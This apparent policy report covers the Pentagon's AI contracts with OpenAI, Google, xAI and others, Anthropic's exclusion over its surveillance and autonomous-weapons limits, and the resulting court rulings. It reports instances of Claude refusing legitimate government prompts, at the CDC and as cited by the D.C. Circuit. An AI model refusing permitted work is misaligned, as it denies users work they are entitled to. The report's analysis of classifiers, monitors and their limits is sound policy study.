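The four prototype agreements are now a small part of a larger program. Its most visible product is GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform that gives staff access to commercial models. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used it in five months, according to the Pentagon. In July, Kelley reported almost 1.7 million users (2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On August 31, the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and Grok were joining Google's Gemini on the platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). About 3 million military and civilian workers have access to the new versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*).

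On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) lists all eight, including chip and cloud companies as well as model developers. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI.

| Company | 2025 prototype award | Model on GenAI.mil, September 2026 | Classified-network agreement, May 2026 |
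|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June | ChatGPT | Yes |
| Google | July | Gemini | Yes |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | July | Grok | Yes |
| Anthropic | July | None | No |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | None | None | Yes |

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from the new arrangements because the company would not drop its limits on military use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work that had relied on Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers by September 10. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading lab can change from month to month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

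Despite wide access, the Pentagon may not have the "agentic workflows" it set out to buy in 2025. In May it said that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil. But in September one official with access told Vincent that users could not build agents there or connect the platform to an inbox. The official could do in 20 minutes at home, on a personal Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. One user's experience cannot refute the Pentagon's count, and features may differ between users, but the count does not show how well the agents work.

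The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay the eight companies, the Miami Herald reported, and an official said that some had active contracts while others had only agreements, with contracts to follow. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no detail about the agreements except that they allow all "lawful operational use", and asked for the full contracts.

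The Bulletin found that nine AI companies had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year. That total covers everything the companies sell to the military, so it is a poor measure of the price of access to frontier models.

### How much leverage the money buys

Even at their ceilings, the 2025 awards are small compared with the labs' other income. Spread evenly over two years, the $800 million total comes to $100 million a year for each lab. OpenAI reported annualized revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, so its award was worth at most about 1% of its revenue at the time. The money actually obligated, about $1 million a year, was closer to 0.01%. OpenAI had also raised $40 billion from investors that March, 200 times the ceiling of its award.

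The awards look even smaller compared with the cost of building AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together invested roughly $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The four Pentagon awards, at their full annual rate, equal about 0.1% of that. Of these companies, only Alphabet, Google's parent, has a lab that won a 2025 award, so the $410 billion indicates the scale of the industry rather than the finances of the Pentagon's suppliers.

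A customer that provides 1% of a lab's revenue can expect good service and perhaps a special version of a model, but it has little chance of deciding what the lab trains next or buying the weights of a model that earns nearly all the lab's revenue. The Pentagon is used to having more bargaining power because it is the only buyer of many weapons. In Silicon Valley it is "not even an important minority buyer", said Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist who helped bring other transaction agreements to technology companies.

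The labs' pricing suggests that they want more than immediate income. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, according to the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which buys for federal agencies. OpenAI and xAI both used their Pentagon awards to launch government divisions. Reflection won a place on the classified networks before it had released any model, and at the time it was reportedly seeking funding at a $25 billion valuation, according to TechSpot. A company spokeswoman called the agreement a precedent for work across the government. A military endorsement may reassure other agencies, corporate customers and investors, and the briefings give labs knowledge of military problems that they could not easily get elsewhere.

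Prestige is hard to separate from ordinary commercial strategy, because a company may sell cheaply now if it expects large production contracts later. Military work can also damage a lab's reputation with its own staff. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 at OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous killing. Google signed a classified-network agreement anyway, which suggests that its managers valued the relationship for more than the award money.

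Competition between the labs gives the Pentagon more leverage than its budget does. Officials reportedly hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept the military's terms, but it had not done so by September, even though it stood to lose its award and its place on the classified networks. After excluding the company, the Pentagon still needed about six months to move most of the classified work to other suppliers.

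## Who decides what a purchased model may be used for

The Pentagon dropped Anthropic over two restrictions on the use of the company's model, Claude. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and must follow the law. They disagreed about whether a company may forbid uses of its model that the law allows.

A lab can limit how its model is used through a contract or usage policy, through technical safeguards around the model, or by training the model to refuse certain requests. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse and can block them. A lab can adjust a classifier without changing the model, but changing a trained refusal often takes more training. A contract limit works only if the customer complies or someone enforces it, while a classifier or refusal can stop a request immediately, even if the customer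 has a legal right to make it.

The commercial version of Claude has all three kinds of limit, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a much thinner set of safeguards. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for military work is purely contractual, and Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the military uses the model.

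### The Pentagon's case for "any lawful use"

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, or by July 8. In the same strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), he told the military to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

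Officials defend the rule by arguing that the president answers to voters and the Pentagon answers to the president, so they should decide how to fight. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to them, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials also say that the law already prevents the abuses Anthropic fears. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military has no interest in it, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. Officials also argue that a company's private limits could jeopardize an operation and put troops at risk, a danger Parnell raised in a statement carried by Common Dreams.

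In practice, "any lawful use" often leaves the Pentagon to set its own limits, partly because elected lawmakers have settled few of these questions. No law bars the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren pointed out to Hegseth. Some of the existing rules are the Pentagon's own policies, which it can change. Tillipman (2026) adds in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the government is the first to interpret what is lawful, and often the only one to do so at the moment of use. A company that objects may have to wait months or years for a ruling.

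Supporters of the rule can reply that Congress is free to pass stricter laws, and that a lab's managers are not accountable to voters. Tillipman, who is critical of the Pentagon, also thinks Congress and the courts should settle these questions. But in late April 2026, Congress was far from passing limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

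The accountability argument is stronger against a company that wants to supervise the military than against one that only declines to sell for certain purposes, since the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may turn down the Pentagon's business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

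President Trump turned that objection into policy on June 5 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum also covers a company's technical ability to prevent uses of its system, whereas the January directive dealt mainly with what a company may forbid.

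### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had accepted much military use before the dispute. Its policy for Pentagon work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its usage limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

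Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael traded draft contract language by email for three months. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

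Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. On weapons, he argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that the necessary safeguards do not yet exist. He supported partially autonomous weapons and accepted that fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defense. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

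Amodei argued that surveillance law has not kept up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He had also warned Michael that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

He did not claim a right to run military operations. He wrote that the Pentagon was entitled to choose another contractor and that Anthropic would help it switch. Hegseth rejected the terms, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Federal courts have since disagreed with one another about the designation.

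The strongest objection concerns who interprets the limits. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" are open to argument, and a commander in the middle of a war may need to know what they cover. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing overseas operation. The dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

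Amodei says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the military's use of Claude case by case. The company also had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on Claude Gov. That answers part of the objection, because the model would not shut off just because the two sides disagreed over the contract.

Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude could do little without the Pentagon's cooperation. When a reporter asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. If Anthropic cannot find out how the military used Claude in a widely reported strike, it has little chance of detecting a secret breach of its terms.

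### OpenAI's clauses

OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement on February 27, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company nevertheless accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes".

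OpenAI argues that a lab can accept the government's authority over lawful use and still protect its red lines, because existing law already restricts the worst uses and the contract cites that law. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which it runs in the cloud, so it can check whether anyone crosses a line. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances provide another check. The company contrasts this approach with that of labs that rely mainly on usage policies, which is a fair criticism of Claude Gov.

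The published clauses are more modest than the red lines.

| Subject | What the published text rules out | What it adds to existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Little, beyond making an existing rule a contract term |
| High-stakes decisions | Taking over decisions that need human approval under the same rules | Little |
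| Weapons testing | Fielding AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems without the testing required by a 2023 Pentagon directive | Possibly keeps the 2023 standard in place |
| Private information | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans, as consistent with the listed laws | Little, since constrained monitoring remains possible |
| Police work | Domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits | Nothing |
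| Surveillance (added March 2) | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | Depends on who interprets it |
| Purchased data (added March 2) | Deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially acquired data | The most, because agencies now buy such data without warrants |

The weapons clause applies only where some other rule requires human control. The main such rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Warren has asked Hegseth how the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. An OpenAI spokesman later told The Intercept that the signed agreement bars any use of the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. Unless an unpublished clause contains that absolute ban, he described a stricter limit than the contract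 sets.

OpenAI also relies on cloud-only deployment to prevent fully autonomous weapons, arguing that such weapons would need a model running on the device. This keeps the model off drones that must operate without a connection, but a model in a data center could still physically choose targets for a connected drone, so the contract and the classifiers still matter.

OpenAI added the last two clauses in the table after a public backlash. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, had told Fortune (2026) that agencies could lawfully buy huge amounts of data and have AI analyze it, which would in effect be mass surveillance. The clause on purchased data addresses his point. But Tillipman doubts how much the amendment achieves. The word "intentionally" could exempt information about Americans that turns up in a broader search, and "consistent with applicable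 laws" may leave the Pentagon to decide what the ban means.

OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Sam Altman described the requirement as "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A modification sounds easier to obtain than a new agreement.

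### If the rules change, or someone breaks them

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so later changes to them would not loosen the contract's terms. OpenAI's national security lead said the company meant "all lawful use" to refer to the law at the time of signing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*.

The published text supports this only in part. Its sentence on testing gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but its sentence on human control refers only to an undated "Department policy". A government lawyer could argue that the phrase means the policy in force when the military uses the model. This soon became a practical question, because Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Only the full contract, which neither side has published, could show whether the old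 version still binds the Pentagon.

OpenAI is better placed than Anthropic to notice a breach on a classified network, because its classifiers can examine requests as they arrive and its cleared staff can investigate. But the public cannot tell how much those staff may see or whom they may tell. The government redacted the whole "System Oversight" section of the February amendment before releasing the document. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but the two companies' classified-network agreements, which The Intercept was still waiting for, may contain one.

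OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated it. Tillipman notes that the misuse would already have happened by then, and ending the contract might not be simple. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement. If OpenAI's deal is an other transaction agreement, the usual law on contract disputes does not apply, and OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated.

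That leaves the safety stack as OpenAI's main protection. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, either side could cite the contract, which gives OpenAI discretion over the stack but lets the Pentagon use the model for all lawful purposes. Hegseth's memo favors the Pentagon, as does Trump's later order that no company should be able to prevent use. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon knew about the stack when it signed. But Altman told employees he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests OpenAI will keep its discretion only while the government values its models enough to tolerate the stack.

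### What Google and xAI accepted

Google amended its contract in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reported. Unlike OpenAI, Google agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The contract reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

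Google says it still opposes two uses of AI, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". The quoted condition may apply only to the weapons or also to the surveillance. If it applies to both, Google could accept domestic mass surveillance with an analyst in charge. Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the contract's wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

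Google has also exercised control by refusing to build something. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. The withdrawal kept Google's engineers out of the project, but it does not limit what the military does with Gemini.

Much less is known about xAI. It agreed to let the military use Grok on classified networks shortly before OpenAI's deal, and Fortune (2026) reported that it too accepted "any lawful purpose". Altman predicted that xAI would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", but he runs a competitor and was not describing a contract. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other companies in the May agreements had accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI, but the reports about Google's safety settings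 suggest the terms vary. Warren asked Hegseth in July whether all eight companies had signed identical language, and how xAI's February terms differed from those announced in May.

### Americans' data, bought in bulk

Suppose a military unit buys the phone location records and social media posts of millions of Americans, then asks a model which of them sympathize with a foreign group the administration has designated as terrorist.

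In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over seven days of a person's location history. It extended that reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Agencies maintain that these rulings cover compelled disclosure but not data purchases, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in an internal memo about *Carpenter*. The House passed a bill to ban many such purchases in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

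The Pentagon does not count these purchases as mass domestic surveillance. Parnell and Amodei meant different things by "mass surveillance," which explains how Parnell could call it illegal while Amodei worried that much of it was legal.

Language models let analysts learn more from the data. Older software mostly linked records through a shared name or phone number. Researchers have used language models to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts from their writing, and to infer political views that writers never stated. An analyst can therefore start with an opinion and search for everyone who seems to hold it.

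Under a term allowing "any lawful use" with no other limits, the search could go ahead if the unit's lawyers found a valid foreign intelligence purpose, which the link to a designated foreign group might provide. Anthropic's limit would very likely forbid the search because it closely resembles the example Amodei gave, but the company would not see the search if it were run on Claude Gov.

OpenAI's original February clauses might have allowed the search as a form of constrained monitoring. The March amendment seems to forbid it, although the Pentagon could argue that the real target was the foreign group and that it had collected the Americans' data only incidentally. The promise about intelligence agencies might not help. In 2020 Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command, a combatant command, had bought location data taken from a Muslim prayer app. OpenAI's classifiers might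 detect a request to sort Americans by opinion, but they might not show how the unit got the data.

As written, OpenAI's amended contract goes further than current law. Its value in this case depends on how the Pentagon interprets "deliberate" and whether OpenAI's staff can see enough to object.

### A refusal in the middle of an operation

An officer with ten minutes to decide whether vehicles approaching a convoy are hostile might ask a model to compare drone footage with intelligence reports. A contract limit cannot stop the model from answering, though an officer unsure about the limit might hesitate. A classifier could block the request, though someone with access might override it in time. If the model itself refuses, the officer can rephrase the question, try another model or decide without the comparison.

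The D.C. Circuit majority took this danger seriously. Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic encodes into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". But the best-documented case was in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. The agency used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that anyone at the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even negligently. The episode shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence of how often Claude Gov would do so in combat.

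Tillipman gives two explanations for why the government accepted OpenAI's approach. The more convincing one is that OpenAI defined its limits by reference to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets, whereas Anthropic wanted its own separate prohibitions. The other is that OpenAI's approach removed the risk that a supplier would disable a model during an operation. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of its safety stack. OpenAI said it would run and update its own classifiers, which might be able to block a request, while the monitor on Claude Gov could not intervene. If the Pentagon cared only about interruptions, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it at least as much as Anthropic's.

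The Pentagon can reduce the risk by testing a model on realistic military requests before relying on it and by keeping a second lab's model available. It can also ask for fewer refusals, as it did in the wording that Biddle found and that OpenAI says it rejected. That would help when a refusal is a mistake, but it could also remove refusals that would have prevented a mistake. Amodei's argument about unreliable models applies to both kinds of error, since a model that misjudges a target may also misjudge when to refuse.

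Time pressure also weakens the human check that all sides say they want. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked Congress for a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because a person with less time than that may approve whatever the system proposes. Unlike a refusal, a confident wrong answer gives the officer no sign that they should look elsewhere. In a study cited by Just Security, five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%.

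## Excluding a supplier: the Anthropic designation in court

The Pentagon could have stopped using Claude without declaring Anthropic a security risk. An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can let the contract run out, end it early or buy from a competitor. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do this and offered to help it switch to another supplier. An exclusion also binds other companies. A contractor that builds Claude into software it sells to the Air Force can keep doing so if the Pentagon merely declines to buy Claude, but has to take Claude out if the Pentagon excludes Anthropic.

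Agencies normally bar a contractor through suspension and debarment, a procedure that gives the company safeguards before it loses its right to compete. The Pentagon instead relied on two laws meant to protect its technology from tampering. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls one of them "rarely used".

### From ultimatum to removal order

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth threatened two actions with opposite effects. A supply-chain risk designation would remove Claude from military systems, while invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires, would keep it there. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the meeting and described his threat to use the act to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the government did not dispute her account.

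Anthropic refused on February 26, a day before Hegseth's deadline. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company, and said no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a cloud company with a military contract from renting servers to Anthropic for any purpose.

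Some agencies complied within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, soon issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

The formal process came afterward. Emil Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael, who was also the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. The California court dates that order March 5, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit dates it March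 6.

Michael's memo argued that Anthropic had become an unacceptable threat during the negotiations. He wrote that the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted an "approval role" in operations, turned hostile in the press and questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

The support for these points was uneven. Michael later traced the "approval role" to a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the requirement would be a serious burden in combat. The complaint about active operations rested on one remark by an Anthropic executive to a Pentagon contractor. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told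 the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Hegseth used two statutes at once. Both let an official exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", but they define the term differently and send disputes to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
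| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | An agency's information technology, including work by subcontractors |
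| Required written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

As a further safeguard, Section 3252 requires the secretary to explain to committees of Congress which milder measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

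Because of the split in jurisdiction, Anthropic had to sue twice. On March 9 it filed a lawsuit in California against the Section 3252 designation and the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, and a petition in the D.C. Circuit against the exclusion under Section 4713.

### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that restored the situation as it stood before February 27. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay.

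On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that Section 3252 covers covert acts such as hidden code, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary preparing sabotage. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had stated that no milder measure would work, but the record did not show that anyone had considered one. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, instead of from the intelligence under secretary.

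The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the case. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. A week later Michael cited only the risk from new versions of Claude. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

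To win its claim that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech, Anthropic had to prove that the speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied on the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. For two years the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits while granting Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and praising its product.

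Lin also found that the government had violated due process by barring Anthropic without warning. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all business with the company. Lin ruled against Anthropic on its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she repeated that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's reasoning

The exclusion under Section 4713 remained in force throughout. On April 8 a three-judge panel accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" but refused to suspend the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The panel gave more weight to the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. Hegseth reaffirmed the exclusion on June 3, and Anthropic filed a second petition to cover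 that decision, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

On September 25 the panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with the words of the statute. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, he read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under this reading, neither word requires a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what the company does, not why.

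He then applied the definition to Claude. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model to prevent certain tasks, and he reasoned that shaping the model's design this way "manipulates" the product to "deny" a function. In his view, the Pentagon could cite past refusals and the dispute over the overseas operation as reasons to doubt that Claude would perform when needed, without having to show that Anthropic planned to sabotage anything.

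Anthropic answered that it has no "kill switch" for a model the Pentagon has already installed. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions.

The majority also excused the Pentagon for not using milder measures or giving advance notice. Katsas wrote that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. The Pentagon had given Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19 and later considered the company's objections. Since those objections failed, the majority concluded that hearing them earlier would have made no difference. This reasoning gives an agency little incentive to warn a supplier in advance, because an official who has already announced an exclusion is unlikely to reverse it.

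### How training gives a lab lasting influence

The argument about new versions could apply to every AI lab. Once Anthropic delivers a version of Claude Gov, the weights stay fixed, and the company cannot patch the model as a software company patches a program. To improve Claude, it trains a new model that replaces the old one.

During that training, Anthropic chooses what the model refuses and which values it weighs, partly through a written constitution. The Pentagon can accept the new behavior along with the new abilities, or keep an older version while rivals and adversaries move ahead. Katsas considered the second option unrealistic because the military cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". A supplier with no access to an installed model can therefore still influence how the military's AI behaves a year later.

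That influence is real, but it is a smaller danger than the one Michael first described. Anthropic exercises it before delivery and cannot use it to interrupt an operation. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version with prompts that resemble real military tasks, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Lin found no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw. They still might, because testers see only how a model responds to the prompts they try and could miss a rare refusal.

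A lab's influence over the Pentagon also depends on whether the Pentagon can use other suppliers. If it had only one and models improved quickly, it would have to accept almost any new version. By May 2026 it had agreements with several model developers for its classified networks, so it could reject a version it disliked and turn to another lab. This competition let the Pentagon replace Claude and reduced Anthropic's influence over it.

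OpenAI, Google and xAI also train new versions of their models, so training alone cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Unlike them, Anthropic refused a contract term. The government's best argument is that a lab that openly rejects some military uses may be more likely to train its next model to refuse them. This worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction, and Lin found no factual basis for believing that Anthropic would secretly alter a model.

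### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, especially "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". From those words and the legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with subversive acts carried out by deception. On her reading, the statute would not cover a supplier that states its restrictions openly and enforces them honestly.

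The wording partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, which suggests the others do not require malice. But if "manipulate" covers any skillful control of a product, it includes most sabotage and unwanted functions, and Congress would have had little reason to list them separately.

Henderson's objection to the consequences is harder to answer. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon dislikes presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or face the same designation. A law that protects the military from tampering would also help officials win disputes over contract terms.

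### How both judgments can stand

The two courts ruled on different legal actions. Lin could not set aside the exclusion under Section 4713 because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review exclusions under that section. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower Section 3252. Anthropic can fall outside Section 3252, which covers an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system, and still fall under Section 4713, which covers a "person" that might "manipulate" a product.

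| Measure | Claimed legal basis | Position after September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies, February 27 | Presidential authority | The California court barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on any business with Anthropic, February 27 | None, as the government conceded | The California court found it unlawful |
| Pentagon designation, March 3 | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The California court set it aside |
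| Pentagon exclusion, March 3 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | In force |

A defense contractor may therefore use Claude in its commercial business, but not in work that brings Claude into the Pentagon's systems. Civilian agencies may also buy Claude, because the exclusion still in force covers only the Pentagon and its contractors.

The free-speech rulings are harder to reconcile. Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy. Lin found that this speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit found that it was not, and that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Hegseth made both determinations on the same day, after the same dispute.

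The courts differed partly because Lin was also judging the public announcements, which went far beyond military procurement and contained the harshest language. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion and deferred more to the Pentagon on national security. But Lin had also considered whether the refusal alone would have led to the designation. The government had told her that it feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights, so she inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by signing. If she was right, the D.C. Circuit's account of the motive is incomplete.

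### What other labs risk

Under the majority's definition, almost every frontier lab could qualify as a supply-chain risk. For example, training Claude to refuse to help make biological or nuclear weapons also shapes a product to decline a function. OpenAI's classifiers could meet the definition too. Google agreed to adjust its filters, but it could still qualify because it trains each new version of Gemini.

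Besides meeting the definition, an agency must find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. These requirements should protect a lab that has no dispute with the Pentagon, but they offer less protection to one that does, because the majority deferred to Hegseth's judgment on both requirements.

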